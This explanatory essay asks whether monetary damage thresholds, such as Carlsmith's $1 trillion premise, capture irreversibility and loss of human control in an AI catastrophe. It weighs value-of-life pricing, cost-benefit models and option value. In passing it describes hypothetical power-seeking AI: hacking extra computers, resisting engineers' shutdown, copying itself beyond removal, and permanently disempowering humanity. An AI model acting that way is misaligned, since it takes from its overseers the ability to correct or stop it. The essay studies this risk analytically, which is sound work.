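# Whether monetary damage captures irreversibility and loss of control in AI catastrophe

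## What is the dollar threshold, and what is it meant to mark?

A dollar threshold is a sum of damage above which people count an AI system's behaviour, or the risk of it, as high-impact or catastrophic. Such thresholds appear in AI laws, AI companies' safety policies and philosophical arguments about the technology's long-run danger. They are appealing because unlike losses, such as a burnt factory and a week of cancelled flights, can be added up and compared in money. But the people who worry most about an AI catastrophe mainly fear that humans will lose the ability to direct or stop the systems they have built and be unable to regain it, which a sum of money may or may not reflect.

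### Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a much-discussed version of the worry. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a chain of claims that readers could dispute one at a time. The chain ends in an existential catastrophe, which he describes, in a phrase from the philosopher Toby Ord, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His six premises concern the years up to 2070, and each assumes the ones before it:

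1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring real power (scientific research, military strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
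4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

He puts a probability on each premise and multiplies them to roughly 5 per cent, a figure he later raised to more than 10.

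Carlsmith calls behaviour "misaligned" when a system's designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. If a trading program loses money because it misjudged a share price, that failure is not misalignment, because its objective was still the right one. Misaligned behaviour looks competent. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile that follows the wrong target, rather than a nuclear plant that melts down, and to an employee who steals from the company, rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

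"Power-seeking" is narrower than misaligned behavior. It means active efforts by a system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to town A while leaving town B dark. This behavior is misaligned and could do real harm, but it doesn't threaten the whole future. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries to town A, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith expects misaligned behavior to lead to power-seeking fairly often in capable planners, because power helps with almost any objective. He also lists this step among the main places where the argument's abstractions could mislead.

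### One trillion dollars

The fourth premise needs a size threshold because power-seeking can be trivial. Carlsmith gives examples that are too minor to support a case for existential risk. In one, taken from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, a robot police officer pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as people tell it. In another, a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shuts it down. The premise specifies "high-impact" power-seeking, which Carlsmith glosses in brackets as "say, collectively causing >$1 trillion dollars of damage". A footnote specifies 2021 dollars.

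The word "say" makes the sum an illustration of "high-impact", and another round number could have replaced it. Carlsmith does not think his premises are precise enough for a prediction market, and he invites others to sharpen them. "Collectively" means that the trillion is a total over many systems and many failures, so a thousand incidents at a billion dollars each would satisfy the premise as well as a single trillion-dollar incident.

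Carlsmith's comments on the fourth and fifth premises show what the threshold is for. He expects "warning shots", early cases below the threshold in which comparatively weak systems seek power and people catch and correct them. He expects a good number of these before any really high-impact failure, so the fourth premise comes true only if people have seen the warnings and not responded well enough. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to prevent failures that cause trillions of dollars in damage, including market pressure and self-interest. If the damage gets that high anyway, correction itself has failed in some way. The threshold therefore separates contained incidents from failures large enough to suggest that human control is in danger, and the dollar figure serves mostly as a sign of that danger.

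Carlsmith compares the threshold with the costs of three past disasters. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion and the Chernobyl nuclear accident about $770 billion, both in 2021 dollars. For Covid-19 in the United States, he cites an estimate of about $16 trillion by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. The three figures come from separate studies and may not count the same kinds of loss, so they give orders of magnitude at best. By these figures, the threshold is about 1.3 times the cost of Chernobyl and a sixteenth of the pandemic's cost to the United States.

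Covid-19 cost many trillions of dollars, yet governments, courts and firms went on making decisions throughout, so a trillion-dollar loss does not by itself show that people have lost control. The loss in the fourth premise is alarming because misaligned systems that seek power cause it. Carlsmith draws this contrast early in the report, where he writes that damage from a plane crash or a meltdown "remains passive". Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it, as a capable power-seeking system would. His comparisons for scale are all passive harms, so they help a reader picture the amount of loss but leave out the active opposition that, on his own account, sets AI apart.

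The trillion-dollar threshold is also well short of the catastrophe itself, and it isn't an estimate of what the catastrophe would cost. Carlsmith describes a trillion dollars as about six Katrinas and stresses the "very big difference" between that and the complete disempowerment of humanity. He thinks things would look dire by the time damage reached that level, but he does not treat disempowerment as a foregone conclusion, and he needs a separate premise, the fifth, to get there.

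### Two things a sum of money can do

People use money in two ways when they talk about disasters. A damage tally adds up harm that has already occurred, meaning destroyed property, lost output, and injuries that have been assigned a price. A full monetary valuation puts a price on everything a decision puts at stake, including deaths, risks that may never come to pass, and choices people will no longer have.

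After a small breach in an ageing dam, an assessor might count four million dollars of damage in the town below, mostly ruined floors and drowned livestock. To decide whether to rebuild the dam, the town council has to estimate how likely a full collapse is and what it would be worth to avoid the deaths, the loss of the only reservoir and perhaps the end of the town. Its answer might run to hundreds of millions. Both figures can be right, because the assessor is counting damage already done and the council is valuing the prevention of damage that may never happen. If the dam then stands for a century, the assessor's count will still be four million, and the council's valuation may still have been sound.

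Carlsmith's threshold is a tally of the damage that the systems have caused across all incidents. But in his remarks on the same premise, he writes that "the biggest costs of PS-misalignment failures are to the long-term future" (PS stands for power-seeking). A tally cannot include those costs, because they have not happened yet and some consist of futures that never will. They belong to a valuation, if money can express them at all. Carlsmith does not add the two together, so using "cost" in both senses does not undermine his argument, but it can still mislead readers. Someone who objects that a trillion dollars is an absurdly low price for human control is criticizing a valuation that the premise does not contain. It is also a mistake to wait for the tally to reach a trillion dollars before treating the situation as grave, because Carlsmith thinks most of what matters lies beyond that point.

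### Irreversibility and loss of control

A change is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or if undoing it would take too much money, effort or time to be practical. The definition includes the second case because hardly anyone reserves the word for physical impossibility. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It similarly covers both cases under the heading "Difficult or impossible to reverse", which describes persistent changes that either require "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" or are permanent.

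Loss of control is harder to define, and the main definitions differ on whether it must be irreversible. In the *Code of Practice*, it covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't specify how long the loss must last. Engineers who could not shut a model down on Tuesday but regained the ability on Thursday would have lost control for two days, in the ordinary sense of the words. The Code lists reversibility separately, alongside speed and the tendency to set off other risks, as a characteristic that can contribute to a systemic risk but that a given risk may lack.

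By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes difficulty of recovery part of the definition. The report, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Two days without a working off-switch would not qualify if everyone could see how to restore it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a survey of how the literature uses the term, makes the same distinction: the European wording does not necessarily imply irreversibility, while the report's definition and several other expert statements imply that there is no clear way back.

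"No clear path" still describes what people can see, and a path might exist that nobody has found yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the wording, so that regaining control is now "either extremely costly or impossible". If regaining control is impossible, the loss is plainly irreversible. But "extremely costly" also covers cases where people could recover if they paid enough, and whether those count as irreversible depends on whether anyone would in fact pay. Carlsmith describes such a case, in which a misaligned system has made so many copies of itself that removing them all would require people to shut down the internet or destroy every existing computer, a cost that an economist could at least try to estimate.

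One branch of the newer definition therefore refers to cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which proposes ways for authorities to respond to such events, calls the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" critical and bases its classification of incidents on it. However, the cost it refers to is that of regaining control, which could differ widely from the damage the systems have done in the meantime.

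Other writers treat loss of control as a matter of degree. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, notes that a chatbot which gets around one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. It also quotes the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, which defines loss of control as a human operator being unable to prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or unable to "revert the system to a previous safe state". The institute grades its warnings from 0 to 5. A term that covers everything from a misbehaving chatbot to the end of human self-government needs a measure of severity, which is partly why a dollar figure looks attractive.

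The definitions also differ on who, if anyone, gains the control that people lose. The 2026 safety report covers only what it calls active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It sets aside the passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI system gaining it. The European wording is the most useful of these as a starting point for a question about money. It leaves out reversal, so one can ask separately whether people have lost control and whether they can regain it.

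### From lost control to existential catastrophe

Disempowerment, in Carlsmith's fifth premise, is the far end of this scale, where nearly all of humanity permanently loses effective influence over what happens to it. A separate premise makes the value claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose that path knowingly and objects to disempowerment that nobody intended.

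He defines the catastrophe itself, in a looser version of Ord's phrase, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the trajectories along which human civilisation could realistically develop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier definition, which the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces to a 2002 paper, explicitly includes permanence. It covers outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Neither definition mentions damage, and a catastrophe in this sense could in principle occur without destroying any buildings.

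"Potential" is hard to define, however. Ord left open how the set of possible futures determines it, though he mentions one option, the value of the best future still open to humanity. Carlsmith points out that a splendid future may remain "open" to a permanent dictatorship, or to AI systems that have taken over, because they could bring it about if they wanted to, even though they never will. Defining the catastrophe as a drastic fall in the expected value of the future would avoid this problem by taking probabilities into account. But then mere bad news would qualify, such as the discovery that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought. Carlsmith leaves the problem unsolved, and it was still unsolved when Greaves (2023) surveyed the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Greaves asks whether the definition should be based on what has happened or on what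 people can expect, and, if the latter, whether the loss is one of expected value or of potential.

The two uses of money differ in the same way. A tally adds up damage that has already happened, while a valuation weighs possible future outcomes by their probability. A valuation could therefore, in principle, count the loss of a future that is no longer possible, provided someone can estimate what that future was worth.

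Suppose two AI failures each cause a trillion dollars of damage. In the first, engineers shut the systems down and the losses are recovered within ten years. In the second, nobody can ever shut the systems down. Carlsmith's threshold treats both the same, but they differ in whether people can still direct and stop the systems, whether people can undo what happened, and which futures remain open to them. Which of these differences can a dollar figure reflect, and can it do so by adding up the damage done, or only by valuing everything at stake?

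## How is harm turned into money, and can the loss of everything be priced?

Analysts pricing a disaster start with things people buy and sell, which already have market prices, and then move on to things nobody sells. Each step away from the market requires more assumptions. Analysts have to assume a price for deaths, and pricing the loss of humanity's future requires assumptions that few economists would defend.

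### From ruined floors to statistical lives

To value the damage in the town below the breached dam, the analyst starts with the cost of repairs. Builders can quote for new floors, and farmers know the price of a cow. If repairing a barn would cost more than the barn was worth before the flood, the analyst normally uses its pre-flood value, since the owner could buy a similar barn for that amount.

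Damage also includes lost output. A bakery that shuts for six weeks loses its sales, minus what it saves on flour and fuel. For a whole country, economists compare gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, with a forecast of what it would have been without the disaster. An analyst who adds the price of a wrecked oven to all the profits it would have earned counts the same loss twice, because the price already reflects the bread that buyers expect to bake in it.

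A riverside wood where townspeople walk has no market price, so economists estimate willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to keep it. They can ask people in a survey or infer the amount from behaviour, such as how much more buyers pay for houses near the wood. They can also ask how much money people would accept to lose the wood. A person's wealth limits how much they can pay but not how much they could ask for, and the gap between the two amounts becomes important when someone's life is at stake.

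Economists also use willingness to pay to price the risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who are each asked how much they would pay to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million in total, and the cut in risk would mean one fewer death among them on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. The agency adds that it isn't what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

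Most of the evidence on the value of a statistical life comes from comparing pay in jobs with different risks of death. In the 1990s, the EPA based its figure on 26 studies, of which 21 made this comparison and five asked people directly. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, gives $14.2 million for 2025. The department's 2024 value was $13.7 million, close to the $13.6 million given for the US health department in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (Kearsley, 2025). The agreement is reassuring about ordinary regulation, where the risks resemble those that workers accept for higher pay.

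### Inside the $16 trillion

Carlsmith's largest comparison, the cost of Covid-19 to the United States, shows how much of a disaster's estimated cost can come from these methods. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) adds up four kinds of loss, and the *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"* gives the arithmetic.

| Loss | Calculation | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
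|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Gap between official GDP forecasts made in January and July 2020, summed to 2030 | 7,592 | 47% |
| Early death | 625,000 deaths × $7 million | 4,375 | 27% |
| Lasting illness | 3.2 million survivors of severe disease × 1/3 × 35% of $7 million | 2,572 | 16% |
| Anxiety and depression | 79 million adults × $20,000 | 1,581 | 10% |

The values assigned to death and illness therefore add up to $8.5 trillion, or 53 per cent of the total. None of that sum passed through a market, and much of it was for harm that had not happened yet. The United States had recorded about 190,000 Covid deaths by late September 2020. Cutler and Summers assumed another 5,000 a week for a year, then added 40 per cent for deaths missing from the official Covid count. They took the 35 per cent loss of health from studies of chronic lung disease. Their figure of $20,000 for a year of anxiety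 or depression is a fifth of a low estimate of the value of a healthy year.

The price of a life has a large effect on the result. Cutler and Summers call their $7 million conservative and mention $10 million as the usual figure in environmental and health policy. At $10 million, the deaths and lasting illness would cost $9.9 trillion instead of $6.9 trillion, and the total would rise to about $19 trillion. Choosing between two defensible prices therefore changes the total by three times Carlsmith's threshold. Cutler and Summers's forecast of deaths was also too low. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts the eventual American toll at 1.3 million, which would cost $9.1 trillion even at the lower price.

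The $16 trillion total also seems to add lost output in 2012 dollars to health losses in more recent dollars, which would make it somewhat too low. The chart behind the output figure shows GDP in 2012 dollars, and the yearly gaps on it add up to the $7.6 trillion in the table. None of this changes the order of magnitude, and the lost output from Covid-19 alone exceeds a trillion dollars. But Carlsmith's use of the $16 trillion suggests that he counts the dollar value assigned to deaths as damage, so anyone who applied his threshold to a real AI failure would have to decide which deaths to count and at what price.

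### What money does well

Despite these difficulties, a common unit has advantages. An AI failure might close a port for a week, corrupt hospital records and kill twelve people. Without some rate of exchange, nobody could say whether that was worse than a failure that closed two ports and killed nobody. Carlsmith's collective total also requires a unit that can be added up. Severity grades can't be added, because ten incidents at grade 2 don't make one at grade 20.

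Outsiders can also check a monetary estimate if its makers publish their calculations. Readers can see the problem with the 2012 dollars because Cutler and Summers printed the chart. A panel's verdict that an event was "severe" gives them much less to check. Monetary estimates still depend on judgement, as the $7 million figure shows, but a reader who prefers $10 million can substitute it and see how the estimate changes.

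The strongest reason to price harm in money is that prevention costs money. Cutler and Summers put the cost of testing 100,000 people for Covid-19, in a place with high infection, at about $6 million. They estimated that the tests would find about 5,000 cases and prevent about 2,750 further infections, averting 14 deaths and 33 severe or critical cases. They priced the avoided harm at $176 million, about 30 times the cost. A health minister couldn't make that comparison if the harm were described only as a list of symptoms. Cutler and Summers are valuing a decision here, because the 14 deaths would be in the future, and they use the same price per life as in their count of the pandemic's losses.

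### How much to pay to prevent a catastrophe

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley extend this kind of comparison to disasters that could kill most of humanity. They ask how much a government should spend to prevent such disasters if it follows ordinary cost-benefit analysis and gives future generations no special weight. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, argue that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important because enormous numbers of future people might otherwise never live. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices by living people for minuscule cuts in risk, and voters wouldn't accept those sacrifices.

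They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They derive a combined risk of about 17 per cent over the next century, or 1.85 per cent per decade, from Toby Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. On their assumptions, an American alive today has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

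Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures, including better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they assume it would cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which comes to 181,500 expected lives across 330 million Americans. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this sum at 7 per cent a year for ten years, as though every benefit came at the end, and still get $646 billion.

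These inputs are cautious. With a price of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a cut of half a percentage point instead, the benefits come to more than 20 times the cost. The assumed cut in risk matters most and has the least evidence behind it. The paper defends it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which it calls a low bar. On the cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 of a percentage point, which leaves some room for error. But a sceptic who thinks the true cut is ten times smaller than the paper's figure could accept every other step and still reject the conclusion.

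Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to AI alone. He starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. His model has one representative person, who can spend part of her income on reducing the chance of extinction. After a period of about ten years, humanity either dies out or survives. She chooses her spending, x, to make the following sum as large as possible:

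u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here y is her income, u is the satisfaction she gets from what she consumes now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction if she spends x, V is the value of the life she would have afterwards, and β reduces that value because she has to wait for it. At the best choice, one more dollar of spending would cost her as much in lost consumption as it gained her in safety. Jones rearranges that condition into a formula for s, the share of income she should spend:

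s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. If her life is worth $10 million and she consumes $56,000 a year, v is about 180. With a risk of 1 per cent and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, and s is about the same.

The full model yields much larger numbers. In Jones's baseline, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, the best share falls to 8.3 per cent. If the person also values one future generation as large as the present one, the share rises to 29.5 per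 cent.

Because nobody knows these inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was tiny or money hardly reduced it. Such cases aren't far-fetched, since a risk of 0.1 per cent is enough to make the best level zero when everything else stays at the baseline. Jones chose the ranges himself, so the fractions describe his uncertainty and are not evidence about how well safety spending works.

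Both calculations put a price on death, but neither puts one on loss of control. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes Jones's two worst cases, in which a malicious person uses AI to make something like a supervirus or a superintelligent AI wipes people out. Everyone can die in either case, whereas the disempowerment in Carlsmith's argument need not kill anyone. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, his comments on Jones's paper, the economist Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked about existential catastrophes that don't end in death, such as an extreme concentration of economic and political power. He also asked whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Jones's baseline treats them as the same, since he adds up what each living person would pay to stay alive.

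### A trillion dollars in lives

At the transport department's current price of $14.2 million per statistical life, Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold equals about 70,000 expected deaths. But Carlsmith specified 2021 dollars, and the department's price for that year was $11.8 million, which gives about 85,000 deaths. Cutler and Summers's $7 million gives about 143,000. Since officials raise the price of a life as incomes grow, a dollar threshold adjusted only for inflation will represent fewer and fewer deaths.

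Shulman and Thornley cite an average of about 41,000 deaths a year on American roads. At $14.2 million each, these deaths cost about $580 billion a year and in about 21 months pass a trillion dollars, the level of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. But, as in the pandemic, people remain in charge and can still change speed limits, recall cars and close roads.

The same multiplication for everyone alive, eight billion deaths at $14.2 million each, gives about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. This total applies an American value to every life. Many countries use much lower values because poorer people have less money to pay for safety, and using those values would reduce the total without making the catastrophe any less bad. The total also leaves out people who would have been born later and anything else humanity might have gone on to do. The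 method that produced the $14.2 million figure cannot support treating this total as the price of extinction.

### Where the prices stop working

The price of a statistical life comes from small risks. The EPA says its rules typically reduce the risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 per year. Jones's baseline risk of 1 per cent over ten years averages about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is at the edge of that range. Shulman and Thornley's cut of 0.055 of a percentage point over a decade is well inside it. The price can't be scaled up to certain death. Hardly anyone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk could pay $14.2 million to avoid being killed tomorrow, and someone asked how much she would accept to be killed may well refuse any sum.

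The philosopher John Broome's 1978 paper *Trying to Value a Life* objects to valuing a life by the payments people accept for small risks of death. Suppose a government plans a project that will kill one person. If everyone knew who it would be, that person would demand an unlimited sum, and the project would fail any test based on compensation. If nobody knows, each citizen will accept a small risk for a modest payment, and the project may pass. The government knows in both cases that someone will die. Broome argued that not knowing the victim's name cannot make the death less bad, so the price people accept in that ignorance isn't the value of the life.

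Economists can reply that people often accept small risks for money, and that a government should respect the choices they make with the information they have. This is a good defence of spending on road safety, but it doesn't answer Broome's point that somebody will certainly die. His objection is weaker against a small risk of extinction. On a busy road network, some deaths are nearly certain, though we don't know who will die. With a 1 per cent risk of extinction, most likely nobody dies, and people who pay to reduce the risk know exactly who the victims would be. They can put a sensible price on a small cut in that risk, but they can't multiply it to get the price of certain extinction, because the amount they will pay for each further cut changes as the risk grows and their money runs out.

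Cost-benefit analysis relies on a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. The EPA describes the test similarly and warns that it ignores how gains and losses are distributed. Extinction poses a separate problem because it would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Jones avoids this problem by asking living people in advance what they would give up for safety, but people who have not been born can't take part.

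If people survive but lose power permanently, there is someone to compensate, at least in principle. But money is useful only to people who can keep and spend it, which requires courts, banks and governments that still respond to them. People who have lost effective influence over their future can't count on these institutions. A payment, however large, would not restore what they had lost if the AI systems could cancel it at will.

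Courts already accept that money won't repair some harms. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court required anyone seeking a permanent injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, to show among other things an irreparable injury for which money is an inadequate remedy. The Court had earlier observed in *Amoco v. Gambell* (1987) that money can seldom make up for environmental damage, which is often permanent. But judges can find a harm irreparable and still weigh it against other interests. In *Amoco*, the Court let oil exploration go ahead because it thought the injury unlikely and the companies stood to lose money they had already committed.

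The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has tried to adapt damages to AI catastrophes. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he calls some harms "practically non-compensable." He includes extinction and disasters that stop the legal system from working, because nobody could then bring a lawsuit or collect the award. He also includes losses too large to insure, such as the deaths of a million people, which would bankrupt the company long before it had paid.

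Weil would charge companies for these risks in smaller cases that do reach court. If an AI system did modest damage in a way that could have gone much worse, the court would award ordinary damages for the harm and add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took in deploying the system. Weil gives the example of a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $14.2 million per death, the company would owe about $115 billion, nearly all of it for the extinction risk.

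Courts would spread that sum over the smaller cases and put most of it on those where precautions against the actual harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. The sum is still huge. Weil understands that insurance policies now tend to cover at most about $10 billion, though his paper assumes that companies might be able to insure losses of up to $1 trillion. He thus uses a trillion dollars as the point where compensation stops being practical, whereas Carlsmith uses it to define high-impact behaviour. Existing American law would also be an obstacle, since it allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and limits their ratio to ordinary damages. Weil thinks that juries needn't estimate the risk accurately so long as they aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. That is plausible for frequent accidents, but it is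 hard to see how anyone would find out whether juries were biased about a risk that nobody has ever observed.

Weil's proposal depends on both uses of money. The jury tallies the damage from the injury in court, while the punitive award rests on a valuation of what might have happened. The expected payment is meant to make companies more careful before deployment, and it can do that even if nobody could ever use it as compensation. Weil doesn't claim that money could make up for extinction.

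### Values that share no scale

Some philosophers object to measuring every loss in money. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A small improvement to one option can show that the two aren't equal. Suppose a company offers to make every household in a town richer if the town permanently lets it make all public decisions. A resident may judge that neither the offer nor self-government is better. If the two were equal in value, another $100 per household would make the offer better. If she still judges neither better after the company adds the $100, they weren't equal, and no dollar amount represents what self-government is worth to her.

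Raz also thought that refusing to trade something can be part of valuing it, so a person who would sell a friendship for the right sum has misunderstood friendship. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argued more broadly that people value things in different ways, including love, respect and use, and that a market price suits only some of these ways. On her view, a survey that asks citizens what they would pay for a public good treats them as shoppers, when they should be giving one another reasons. Her objection applies especially to losing control over AI, because the power to decide things together is part of what people would lose.

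Ruth Chang accepts that some values cannot be measured precisely but denies that this makes them impossible to compare. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argued that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She has also pointed out that comparing a great example of one value with a trivial example of another is often easy. For example, losing all self-government for ever is clearly worse than losing a day's wages. If Chang is right, people can judge humanity's permanent disempowerment to be worse than modest spending on prevention without first putting a monetary value on disempowerment.

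The usual reply is that every policy choice implies a price anyway. If a government refuses to spend C dollars to cut the chance of a disaster by p, it acts as if the disaster would cost less than C/p. A government that accepted Shulman and Thornley's estimates and still refused the $400 billion package, which cuts the risk by one in a thousand, would be acting as if a global catastrophe cost less than $400 trillion. At the transport department's current price per death, five billion deaths alone come to about $71 quadrillion. The comparison is useful because it shows that such a refusal conflicts with a claim to take the risk seriously.

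The EPA put this reply into practice in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on avoided illness and death in a Clean Air Act rule for gas turbines. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency said that its old method conveyed more certainty than was warranted and that it would keep estimating emissions reductions. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) described the change as cutting the value of a life from about $11.7 million to zero. The agency never stated that figure, but if officials compare only dollar totals that leave out avoided deaths, those deaths may carry no weight in the decision. Refusing to price something protects it only if decision-makers have another way to take it into account, such as a rule that forbids certain risks.

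An observer can calculate an implied price from any decision, even a careless one, and that price need not have guided the decision. Two choices by the same government can imply very different prices for the same life. Calculating these prices is a good way to expose such inconsistency, but it doesn't refute Raz or Anderson, who deny that the price measures how much something matters.

### The tally, the valuation and the limit

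These objections affect the two uses of money differently. Broome's argument and the compensation test hardly affect a damage tally. An assessor can enter each past death at $14.2 million by convention, to compare disasters, without claiming that anybody could repay the dead. Incommensurability is more serious, because the assessor has to choose rates of exchange, and different rates can change which of two disasters looks worse. For ordinary accidents, publishing the assumptions makes this problem tolerable. But the tally fails as a measure of an AI catastrophe because, as the evidence from the roads shows, it can pass a trillion dollars while people remain fully in control. It also fails in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to add up the damage.

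The $114 quadrillion figure fails as a full monetary valuation because it applies the price of a small risk to certain death and assumes a compensation that nobody could receive. But Shulman and Thornley's proposed budgets and Jones's don't depend on that figure. They require only a minimum value for a small cut in risk. If preventing the deaths of people alive today already justifies the spending, counting future generations and everything else the analysts left out can only strengthen the case.

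This defence does not extend to arguments for accepting risk. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. A minimum value for survival is not enough to support that conclusion, because whatever the analyst leaves out might reverse it. A minimum based on deaths would also be zero if AI systems disempowered people without killing them. An analyst would then have to ask people directly what they would pay to keep control of their future, which is the kind of question that Raz and Anderson think money cannot answer.

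Lashkari also objected that Jones's representative person decides only once, at the start, and then waits to see whether humanity survives. Real governments learn about the danger as they go, and they can change course only if their earlier decisions allow it. Jones's formula has no term for quasi-option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

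## Can irreversibility be written into a dollar figure?

Two papers showed how to include irreversibility in a dollar figure for forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed whether to develop wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. In both cases, people don't yet know how much the land will be worth to them in its natural state, but they will know more later. They can leave the forest alone and still build the road in ten years, but once they build it they can't get the old forest back.

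A planner who ignores this difference replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and builds if the total is positive. Henry proved that such a planner makes irreversible decisions too often, even if she is indifferent to risk. Her mistake is to treat preservation as permanent, when she can choose again once the new information arrives. Arrow and Fisher called the value of being able to choose again quasi-option value. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older idea of option value that depends on dislike of risk.

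In its material on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD notes that analysts can adapt the usual decision rule to uncertainty and irreversibility as long as there is also an opportunity to learn. If nobody will know more next year than they do today, they gain nothing by keeping the choice open.

### A system with two possible futures

Suppose a company can deploy an AI system that earns 10 units of money now. In the next period, the system either earns another 100 with probability 0.8 or loses 300 with probability 0.2. For simplicity, money in the next period counts as much as money now.

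If the company can never withdraw the system, deployment is worth 10 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 300) = 30. If the company waits but learns nothing, it will still deploy in the next period because the average payoff is positive, but it will have missed the first payment of 10, so waiting is worth 20. If it learns during the wait which kind of system it has, it will deploy a safe one and scrap a dangerous one, which makes waiting worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. Deploying at once with a working off-switch is best, provided the company learns which kind of system it has in time to use the switch. It then also collects the first 10, which brings the total to 90.

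| Choice | Now | Next period, if safe (0.8) | Next period, if dangerous (0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy irreversibly | 10 | 100 | −300 | 30 |
| Wait, then choose blind | 0 | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, then choose with knowledge | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Deploy reversibly | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

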